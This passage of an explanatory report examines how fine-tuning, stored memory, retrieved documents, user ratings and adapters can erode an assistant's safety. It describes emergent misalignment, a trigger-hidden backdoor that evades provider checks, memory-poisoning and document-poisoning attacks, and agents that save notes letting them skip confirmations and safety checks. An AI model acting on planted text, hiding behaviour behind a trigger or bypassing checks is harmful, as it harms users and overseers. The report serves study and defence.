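The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues suggest that the loss of safety may occur because the model forgets some of its safety training as its weights change, or because training it to be more helpful weakens its tendency to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so a customer can do more harm by choosing poor settings.

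These figures are dated, since OpenAI scheduled the last fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models for shutdown in October 2026. More recent estimates of the safety loss from harmless data are lower. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding by Rim and colleagues that benign fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51 per cent in models of the standard design. The tests differ, so the gap does not prove that newer models are more robust. Microsoft (2026) still warns that alignment can be more fragile than teams assume once someone adapts a model.

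A provider can add safety examples to fine-tuning data when a customer leaves them out. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals and other safe behaviour with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0 per cent instead of 91.8. Adding 500 safe examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. Every mixture left the model less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

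### Broad harm from narrow data

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on subjects that the data never mentions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Its replies to questions unrelated to code included praise for Nazi ideology, violent advice and statements that AI should enslave humans.

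On eight such questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The 20 per cent figure calls for some caution because they had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

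In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Because the flawed code was unchanged, Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. An emergently misaligned model could therefore pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

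Later researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code, trained copies on secure code for comparison, and repeated the procedure with a second random seed. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly worse than their secure-code copies both times.

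Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found emergent misalignment in all four open models they tried, the largest with only 27 billion weights. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice instead of code. Between 16.7 and 35.0 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after training on good advice from the same fields. The kind of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no effect after training on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42 per cent after training on medical data.

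There are also doubts about how misalignment is measured. *Position* (2026) reports that training on non-malicious data expressing aesthetic preferences led to 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones, or 5.88 per cent. Some studies of openly harmful data have reported rates no higher than that. Either harmless but unusual data carries the same risk, or the usual test partly measures something other than misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives reason to suspect the test, finding that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour. A low overall rate can also hide a large shift in one behaviour, so the test can understate misalignment as well as overstate it.

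### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The best explanation so far is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model could already produce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, often ones people can interpret. Among the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, one of the most important was a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

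On this account, pre-training text contains many kinds of characters, including villains. A long run of bad answers with no innocent explanation fits a villain better than a helpful assistant, so training on those answers makes the model more likely to respond as a villain on every subject. Insecure code written for a class has an innocent explanation, which would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control.

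Two later studies support this with direct interventions. Vetter and colleagues strengthened one feature in a version of Gemma 3 27B that they had trained on good advice, and 62 per cent of its answers were then misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found persona-related directions in the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.

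Blocking the persona directions also stopped Nadaf's model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a usable remedy. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the version with an educational purpose. If intent is what matters, the educational version should have produced fewer misaligned answers. A 14-billion-parameter model may be too small to show the difference in its answers.

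An honest customer that fine-tunes a model on its own programmers' code, with the usual scattering of mistakes, is probably at little risk of causing emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues note that, when researchers mixed secure and insecure code, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. Who wrote the data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents did. A customer that trains on answers generated by another model therefore has more reason to test the fine-tuned model.

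Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked one model through training and concluded that early stopping would not be a simple fix, because the model's coding skill was still improving as misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each open model every few steps and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that had produced misalignment, that copy had at least 90 per cent of the skill it was supposed to learn. This is encouraging, although a limited test that finds no significant misalignment can still miss a small amount. The method also requires checking for misalignment during training. OpenAI's customers cannot do this step by step, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein instead used a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment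 and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill.

Repairing a model misaligned by fine-tuning may take little additional training. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly quick recoveries but attributed them largely to a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned as the training data changed. A customer who repairs a model this way should test it again after any further training.

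### Who sells fine-tuning, and under what checks

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues used, though it does not mention misuse in its notice on the *Deprecations* page. According to the notice, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only customers who had recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to train new ones, and they will lose that ability on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

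Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In February, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that current customers could keep training both models, and in April Microsoft (2026) was still adding features to its fine-tuning service. After OpenAI's May announcement, the software company Tessl reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

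Microsoft screens the examples a customer uploads for fine-tuning and rejects the job if they contain harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including violence, hate and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible.

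Screening training data works best against careless attackers. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used for training, but GPT-4 classified all 100 examples as harmful, so a stronger screen can catch many more. No screen for harmful content can catch a dataset like Alpaca, which contains nothing harmful. Rejecting very small files helps only if the minimum is high. OpenAI's minimum is ten examples, which is the number Qi and colleagues needed.

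Testing the finished model is the better check because it measures what the training did without having to explain why, so it covers accidents as well as attacks. But a customer can hide the damage behind a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of ordinary test requests and to 63.3 per cent when the trigger was present. Emergent misalignment is another likely gap, because the model may refuse harmful requests but still give dreadful answers to innocent questions. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specifically about deception or insecure code.

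### Customers with good reasons

Developers who want more freedom can cite legitimate jobs that these checks block. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described one on a Microsoft support forum. Ayala's organisation already had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but its fine-tuning job failed because the training data contained violence. The job was meant to train a classifier that needed those violent examples.

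Another developer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 to play fictional characters and says in the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieval cannot keep a personality consistent.

Even removing a model's refusals can be legitimate. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" GPT-4o without examples of refusal, and Wang and colleagues used it for research. Betley and colleagues mention security testers who deliberately fine-tune models to behave badly. A provider cannot tell these people from criminals by reading their training examples. It would have to know who the customer is, what the model is for and who will be able to use it, and a customer can lie about all of these.

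The law does not clearly assign liability when a customer's fine-tuning removes, by accident or on purpose, the safeguards a model's maker added, and the model then does harm. Qi and colleagues think the fine-tuning may break the causal link between the maker and the harm, and that under the law of 2023 it was unclear whether anyone would be liable. They argue that a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, should itself invest in safety and not rely on the original model's training.

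It seems fairest to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. A provider that runs the training can test every finished model, and should do so even if the customer seems reputable. The customer knows what the application is for and should test for failures specific to that use. On this view, fine-tuning is an attack only when someone deliberately removes safeguards in violation of the provider's rules. Safety loss from narrow or harmless data is a foreseeable side effect of a permitted use, and a provider that sells the service shares the duty to check for it.

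### Open weights

A developer can't check how a model is fine-tuned once it has published the weights, because users don't have to send it the training examples or the fine-tuned model. Some people conclude that no provider can control fine-tuning misuse, and that checks on paid services only inconvenience honest customers.

For a model that is already public, this is largely right. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences could require a safety test before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but they concede that such terms are hard to enforce against people who mean harm. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it, because fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones.

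Checks on fine-tuning services are still useful when a model's weights are secret and the model is more capable than open ones. Outsiders can fine-tune such a model only through the provider's service, so checks there restrict access to abilities that an attacker cannot get elsewhere.

The developer of an open model also controls it until release, and could use that time to make it harder to misuse. The two main approaches are tamper-resistant training and removing dangerous material from the training data. Tamper-resistant training prepares the weights so that later fine-tuning on harmful tasks works badly, and Qi and colleagues cite early success with it in smaller models. Removing dangerous material should help if fine-tuning mostly exposes abilities the model already has. An attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which should take far more than ten examples. Qi and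 colleagues caution that a model may still work out harmful behaviour from suitable text.

Results from 2026 suggest that a disposition towards misalignment is harder to remove from a model than a body of knowledge might be. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the disposition out of a model's weights, and none removed it. Filtering stories about villains out of the training data may not work either. Vetter and colleagues traced the persona features to such stories, but they did not train a model without the stories to see whether the features disappear.

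### Evidence that would decide it

For paid services, the most useful experiment would be a blind trial of a provider's checks. Testers would submit a large batch of fine-tuning jobs, most of them ordinary and some legitimate but awkward, like Ayala's classifier. They would mix in narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment, along with attempts to remove safeguards by people who know how the checks work. The provider's case would be strong if nearly every unsafe model failed the checks and nearly every legitimate job went through. If attackers regularly used triggers to get past the checks, the provider would have to limit who can fine-tune or watch how customers use the finished models.

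Measuring the risk to honest customers requires a different test, fine-tuning current large models on real company data. Researchers should fix the questions in advance, use several judges, and compare each fine-tuned model with the original. Most of the alarming rates so far come from data that a language model wrote for the experiment.

For open weights, the answer depends on how much it costs to restore a dangerous ability that the developer removed before release. A developer could measure this by paying independent teams to restore the ability with different amounts of data and computing power. If restoring it costs nearly as much as teaching it to a model that never had it, removal is a useful safeguard, and it is reasonable to hold developers responsible for omitting it. If restoring it costs a few dollars, those who say that no provider can control the misuse of open weights are right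 about existing models, and developers can only decide whether to release the next one.

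## Whether stored user data in a personalised assistant counts as input or as model

A personalised assistant adapts to its user by storing what they write. It may keep this data as notes in a memory, as documents in a searchable store, or as an adapter trained on the user's messages. By the definitions of the three levels, the adapter is part of the model, while the notes and documents are input. However, a note in memory can affect every answer the user gets for years, just as a change to the weights would.

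A team that treats stored user data as input will filter what goes into it and delete bad entries, while a team that treats it as part of the model will also repeat its safety tests when the data changes.

### Two descriptions of the same note

Suppose the mail assistant's memory contains the note "the owner likes short replies". The case for calling this note input is that it acts only through c, and that anyone with access to the memory can read and delete it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. They argue that conventional backdoor attacks, which poison training data, do not carry over to an agent's memory, because the model uses stored records only as examples in its context.

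The case for calling the note part of the model starts from what the owner sees. The owner types a request x and never sees the rest of the context. If m stands for the contents of the memory, the owner is in effect using the function

g_m(x) = f_θ(x, m)

Replacing the stored user data m with m′ gives a new function, g_m′, and replacing the weights θ with θ′ also gives a new function. Someone who can only send requests and read answers cannot tell whether the data or the weights changed. On this view, a safety test run with an empty memory tests a different assistant from the ones regular users have, because theirs contain stored data.

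Most assistants do not load the whole memory, though. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, break an attack on memory into three events: the application stores the planted note, later retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The chance of success is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The application uses an adapter to compute every answer, so an adapter has no retrieval step. Memory is therefore most like part of the model when the application loads all of it into every context, which makes the middle term equal to 1.

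Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call memory poisoning fundamentally different from prompt injection, partly because injected text must be in the context each time it has an effect, while an attacker who poisons memory needs to succeed only once. They are right about the attacker's effort, but the planted note must also be in the context each time, and the application puts it there. Memory therefore works as input, and should be classed as input when deciding how to repair it. Treating memory poisoning as distinct from prompt injection is more useful for deciding what to test.

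### Poisoned memory

An early demonstration was the SpAIware attack of 2024, which planted a note in ChatGPT's memory. In 2025, Dong and colleagues showed with their MINJA attack that an attacker can poison some memories just by asking questions.

This attack works on agents that store past questions and answers and retrieve similar ones as examples. In one test, on an agent that looked up hospital records, the attacker asked about one patient and added a false statement that the records were now under another patient's number. The application stored the exchange, including the faulty reasoning. The attacker repeated this, shortening the false statement each time, until the stored question looked ordinary. When someone else later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved these exchanges and copied their reasoning.

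Across three agents, 98.2 per cent of the attempts to plant a record in memory succeeded, and 76.8 per cent of later questions about the victim produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The attack assumes that all users share one memory, so a planted record can harm people who never saw the attacker's text. The number of people affected therefore does not show whether a risk is at the input or the model level.

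Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital test with a memory that already held six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question. The attack's success rate fell from 62 to 6.67 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94 per cent to zero with Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama, nearly all the planted records still got into the memory, but the model followed the genuine examples.

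Their test used a single pair of patients and matched records by spelling, which favoured genuine records containing the right patient number. In the original study, Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. As the number rose, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one hospital database, but it stayed above 80 per cent on a second database and in a shopping task. A well-filled memory therefore offers some protection but can't be relied on.

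#### Memory in a mail assistant

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) is the study closest to the mail assistant case. It tested five designs of agent memory with four models. Each agent first processed five days of simulated office mail and meetings. An outsider with no direct access to the memory then sent an email or calendar invitation containing a false claim, for instance that a colleague had a new address. The agents stored about 98 per cent of these claims. When the user later made an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to write to that colleague, the planted claim changed what the agent did about 60 per cent of the time.

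A standard prompt injection almost always failed against three of the five designs. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time against a fourth, which stores past actions as examples to follow. The comparison with the memory attacks is uneven, because the injection came from an existing benchmark, while the researchers wrote the memory attacks to match likely requests. The results still show that an agent that resists commands in its mail can treat a false statement in the same mail as true.

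Filters have the same weakness. When Torres and colleagues had ChatGPT look for injections, it caught 85 per cent of the planted messages that contained commands, but only 6 per cent of those that contained false claims or polite requests. A model trained to remove injections caught none of either kind.

As with injection, a planted note arrives through the input, but the model's weights also partly determine how often it gets stored. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents that a user might share with an assistant, telling it to save a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in only 15 of 200 cases meant to influence later actions.

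#### How the application loads its memory

Dash and colleagues compared two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saves notes more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw retrieves a note only if the model searches for it.

| Agent | Attempts that planted a note | Planted notes that changed a later session | Attempts that did both (calculated) |
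|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | about 5% |
| HERMES | 66.67% | 64.70% | about 43% |

The last column shows the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types. Both agents use the same weights, so the eightfold difference comes from the applications. The difference also supports a limited form of the view that stored data counts as model, since memory was far more dangerous in the agent that loads it automatically.

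For some attacks, the benchmark gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as external, so the rates may differ in real use. *MemPoison* (2026) found less variation between agents. In ten agents, poisoned memory shifted between 54.7 and 66.9 per cent of responses towards the attacker's aim. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than entries from the user.

#### Companies that plant recommendations

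Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were already putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links found in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers counted 50 such requests from 31 companies, including health and finance businesses and one security vendor. Free software for making the buttons was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

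These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not give a success rate. It says that the effect varied between assistants and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own product, Copilot. But the method has an advantage over a hostile email because the text arrives as the user's own request. Labelling each note with its source may not help if the user is recorded as the source.

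In the defence proposed by Torres and colleagues, a model scores each proposed note for risk and source before the application saves it, and statements by the user get the highest source score. In their tests, which used emails and invitations, the strictest version let through 15 per cent of hostile notes on average with three of the four models, but 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. A second check when notes are retrieved brought the attack's overall success rate below 12 per cent for the three models and to 20 per cent for Llama. A note planted through a button that submits text as the user would start with a higher source score, though the checks for risky content could still catch it.

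Microsoft classifies the technique as poisoning an agent's context, which treats stored data as input. Its advice to users is consistent with that view, since it tells them to check the saved memories in the assistant's settings and delete any they do not recognise.

### Poisoned document stores

Retrieved documents are easier to classify than memories, because people already think of a document as something a model reads. Documents can still have lasting effects. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that planting five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time. The share of planted text hardly matters here, because the search picks out the few passages closest to the question.

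Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that this test was too easy for the attacker. The application retrieved five passages, so the five planted ones could fill the context and leave the model nothing to compare them with. Korn planted one passage per question and had the basic application retrieve ten. Each planted passage described other sources as outdated and presented a wrong answer as the latest information. Korn ran 921 questions through four designs, all using GPT-5-mini.

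A basic application, which retrieves once and answers once, gave the attacker's answer to 81.9 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. A design in which the model writes code to search and compare a much larger set of passages on the topic did so for 24.4 per cent. Both designs answered about 92 per cent of questions correctly when nobody had planted anything. A third design assigned each passage to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It often seemed to detect the contradiction, but failed to answer 41.4 per cent of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differed from the published design, which may explain part of that failure.

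Korn's attacker did not adapt the passage to the design, so 24.4 per cent may be too low for an attacker who knows how the application works. The difference of nearly 58 percentage points still shows how much a developer can do about poisoned documents without changing the weights. If the false answers were in the weights, reading more documents would not remove them.

### Ratings that reach the weights

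Many assistants let users mark an answer as good or bad. If the application saves the rating as a note about what the user likes, the rating is input. If the developer uses it to train the next version of the model, it affects the weights, and the user who gave it can influence the answers other users get.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how far a user could influence a model through prompts and ratings alone. The attacker prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves only the false one. The model, not the attacker, writes every training answer. The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a model with 7 billion weights on the combined set.

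Before training, the model picked the false statement in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about invented creatures. After training, it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had included the question in the rated conversation. For false financial headlines, the rate was 73 per cent with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, and 34 per cent with none. As in the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

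The results differed on open questions, where the model wrote code with the attacker's chosen security flaw in 60 per cent of its answers but rarely repeated the invented facts. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it repeated the invented facts only 16 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings more easily strengthen what a model already does than add a fact that contradicts what it has learned.

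An attacker who wants an assistant to state a specific false fact would probably do better by planting a note in its memory than by poisoning the ratings used to train it. The note takes effect at once, but it normally affects one user. Poisoned ratings affect everyone who uses the model, though more weakly and less predictably. A developer can also limit poisoned ratings in ways that do not apply to memory, for example by capping how many ratings from one account enter the training data.

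### Adapters trained on the owner's messages

A personal adapter is clearly part of the model, but strangers can still influence it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Panza only on emails the owner had sent, which excludes most of what other people write. But replies often quote the earlier message, and unless the developer removes these quotations, the adapter learns to produce a stranger's words as if they were the owner's.

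The assistant's own drafts can also carry false statements into the training data. If a poisoned note puts a false statement into a draft and the owner sends it, the statement becomes part of the owner's sent mail, and the next round of training will treat it as a genuine example. Published tests of either route seem to be lacking, so nobody knows how often either would work.

Owners can also remove the model's safeguards through training. A provider that lets customers choose the messages used to train an adapter is selling a fine-tuning service and takes on the same risks as any other. Panza and similar assistants train and run on the owner's machine, so no provider can check what they are trained on. Because the owner wanted the change, the people at risk are those who receive what the assistant writes.

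#### The same text as input and as training data

Some applications use test-time learning, which updates an adapter during a conversation to fit the model to what the user is writing about. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the two ways the same text can affect an assistant.

The experiment used 100 sequences of 12 messages, written to begin harmlessly and end in a harmful request. Each sequence went to two copies of the same assistant. In one copy, the weights stayed fixed, so the first 11 messages could affect the final answer only through the context. In the other, the application also trained a small adapter on each of the first 11 messages after answering it, but not on the final request. The table gives the share of the 100 requests for which at least one of ten sampled answers was harmful.

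| Model | Context only | Context and adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 19% | 43% |

Training on the messages added an average of 22.25 percentage points compared with supplying the same messages as context. The gain was 13 points with one answer per request instead of ten. The two copies also gave different answers along the way, so a little of the difference may come from the context. But when Feng and colleagues trained the adapter on other text, such as harmless messages on the same topic, most of the increase disappeared.

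This is the most direct evidence that the distinction between c and θ matters for user data. It matters even though the change to the weights lasts only until the conversation ends, when the application deletes this adapter.

The attacker in this experiment had no permission to train anything and used only the chat window. A safety model screening the incoming messages flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, while a detector for unsafe training missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B. The best available check for this kind of model-level attack was therefore screening the input before it reached the training step.

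### OpenClaw, an agent with both kinds of storage

Luo and colleagues end their June 2026 survey of personalised assistants with a case study of OpenClaw, which they describe as a rapidly adopted autonomous personal agent. They conclude that researchers study each method of personalisation separately, although products combine them. They also object that safety tests ignore differences between users and miss risks that build up over time.

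OpenClaw illustrates the first point. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, it stored what it learned as text and was the harder of the two agents to poison. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also trains the agent's weights on its owner's conversations. After each action, a second model reads the owner's reply or the tool's result and scores the action as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model turns it into a hint for training. The owner can keep using the agent while its weights change.

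In simulations with users from different professions, the agent learned a user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions, more efficiently than memory-based methods. Developers therefore have a good reason to move user data from text into weights, even though the data is then harder to inspect and delete.

Tool results, including any email the agent has opened, are part of the training signal. If the scoring model treated a sentence in a stranger's email as a correction, the stranger would have some influence on the weights, though this risk is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues exclude some material from training, including the requests in which the agent organises its memory. But the main conversation can still both add a note to the memory and change the weights, and deleting the note would not undo the change to the weights.

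### Weaker refusals without an attacker

Stored data can make an assistant less safe even if everything in it is true. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's ordinary life, such as work, hobbies and plans. They tested each model with five memory systems, always retrieving three memories. The table gives the average share of requests that got a harmful answer.

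| Model | No memory | With memory, lowest of the five systems | With memory, highest of the five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

The relative increases range from 15.8 to 243.7 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute them to "intent legitimation", in which the model takes a personal detail as an innocent reason for a harmful request. In their example, the memory shows that the user likes hiking, so the model treats a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires.

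To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on one theme, such as depression or money worries. Harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme, as the explanation predicts. If extra text in the context alone weakened refusals, the increase should have been more even. Memory systems that store detailed episodes generally did worse than one that stores more abstract notes, so a developer can reduce the effect by keeping less detail. Guo and colleagues also reduced it by having the application check whether personal context was making a harmful request look legitimate.

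Personal data can also make answers safer. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which knowing about the user improved safety scores by 43.2 per cent across seven sensitive domains. The same advice about medication may be fine for one person and dangerous for another, and an assistant needs to know something about the user to tell which. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks.

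An assistant can also store bad rules. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes agents that turn a one-off request into a permanent rule. If the owner of the mail assistant once says "just send it" when in a hurry, the assistant may save a note that the owner does not want to confirm messages before they are sent. After several such notes, it might send mail, use more powerful tools or skip safety checks without asking. A filter for hostile text would not catch this because all the text came from the owner.

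These cases leave θ unchanged, but the result resembles the loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data. A developer who notices that an assistant refuses less often than before cannot tell from this alone whether the memory or the weights are the cause. The model view of memory is most useful here. Refusals learned in training are reliable only in the kinds of context where someone has tested them, and two years of notes about a user are a new kind of context.

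### One hostile message in three places

The mail assistant can show what difference the storage makes. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The owner of a small firm sends 2,000 messages a quarter with the assistant's help, 40 of them invoices. A stranger writes to the firm, falsely claiming that the firm's bank account has changed and giving the stranger's own account number as the new one. Assume that when this claim is in the context, each invoice the assistant helps write has a 50% chance of carrying the stranger's account number.

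In the single-context case, the assistant retrieves the message once, while writing one invoice, and saves nothing. The expected number of wrong invoices is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The effect ends with that request unless a later search finds the message again.

The application saves the claim in memory as a note and loads it for all 40 invoices, so the expected number of wrong invoices is 40 × 0.5 = 20. If the owner found and deleted the note after the tenth invoice, the expected number would be 5.

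**In an adapter.** At the end of the quarter, the developer retrains the adapter on the 2,000 sent messages, 20 of which now contain the stranger's account number. That is only 1 per cent of the data. But most of the other messages are not invoices and have no bearing on which account number to use. Among the invoices, the share is 20 out of 40. If p is the probability that the adapter chooses the stranger's account when it writes an invoice, the part of the training loss that depends on this choice is

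L(p) = −20 log p − 20 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5. An adapter that fitted the data perfectly would therefore put the wrong account on another 20 invoices next quarter, half of the total, even if the owner had deleted both the message and the note.

A real adapter might learn much less. Panza's fine-tuning mainly taught style, and an application that puts the right account number into the context would probably override what the adapter had learned. Hillel and colleagues had trouble teaching a model new facts even with ten times as many poisoned examples. But the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results gives a success rate of about 59 per cent for 20 poisoned examples in 2,000. Their examples were designed to plant a trigger, so the figure shows only that 20 examples can be enough to have an effect.

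The owner would also notice 20 unpaid invoices, probably well before the end of the quarter. A less obvious change, such as a preference for one supplier, could stay in the sent mail through many rounds of training.

The table compares these places with a document store that several people share and with the base model.

| Where the false claim is | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How many people it reaches | How to remove it |
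|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single context | Anyone who can send the owner mail | One request | The owner and one customer | Delete the message, so that no later search finds it |
| Memory | The owner, and the assistant when it saves something from mail, web pages or links | Until someone deletes the note | The owner and the customers invoiced; all users if they share the memory | Delete the note and any summaries made from it |
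| Shared document store | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Until someone removes the document | Everyone whose requests retrieve it | Delete the document and its entry in the search index |
| Personal adapter | Whoever chooses the training messages, and strangers whose text is in them | Until someone removes or retrains the adapter | The owner and the customers invoiced | Discard the adapter, clean the training messages and train a new one |
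| Shared base model | Its developer, and indirectly authors of web text and users whose ratings enter training | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the model | Only the developer can retrain or replace it |

Once the claim has spread, the owner needs to delete the note from memory and the 20 invoices from the sent mail before retraining the adapter. Otherwise the next adapter will learn from the old invoices again, or the assistant will use the note to write more wrong invoices that enter the next training set. To remove a merged adapter like Panza's, the owner also needs a saved copy of the original weights.

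To locate the claim, the developer can have the assistant write the same test invoices four times, once for each combination of memory loaded or empty and adapter on or off. The mailbox search should be off throughout to keep the stranger's message out of the context. If the wrong account appears only when the memory is loaded, deleting the note should be enough. If it appears with the memory empty and the adapter on, the adapter has learned it. If it appears with the memory empty and the adapter off, the cause is either in the application's standing instructions, which the developer can read and correct, or in the base model, which only the model's maker can repair.

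## Whether impersonation shows that output is a level of its own

When the mail assistant puts a stranger's account number on an invoice, its developer can trace the error to a message, a note or an adapter. Impersonation may have no such source. A thief can ask an ordinary chatbot for a short email in the style of the firm's owner and get a good one, even though the model's weights are sound and nobody has tampered with its context.

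On one view, output is still only the place where faults in the input or the model appear, not a level of its own, because y = f_θ(c) and so the output can change only if c or θ changes, apart from the random choice of tokens. Cui and colleagues used part of this reasoning when they objected that the cause of a bad answer could be anywhere in the system. Taken further, the reasoning would treat the thief's request as a bad input, or the model's failure to refuse it as a fault in its safety training.

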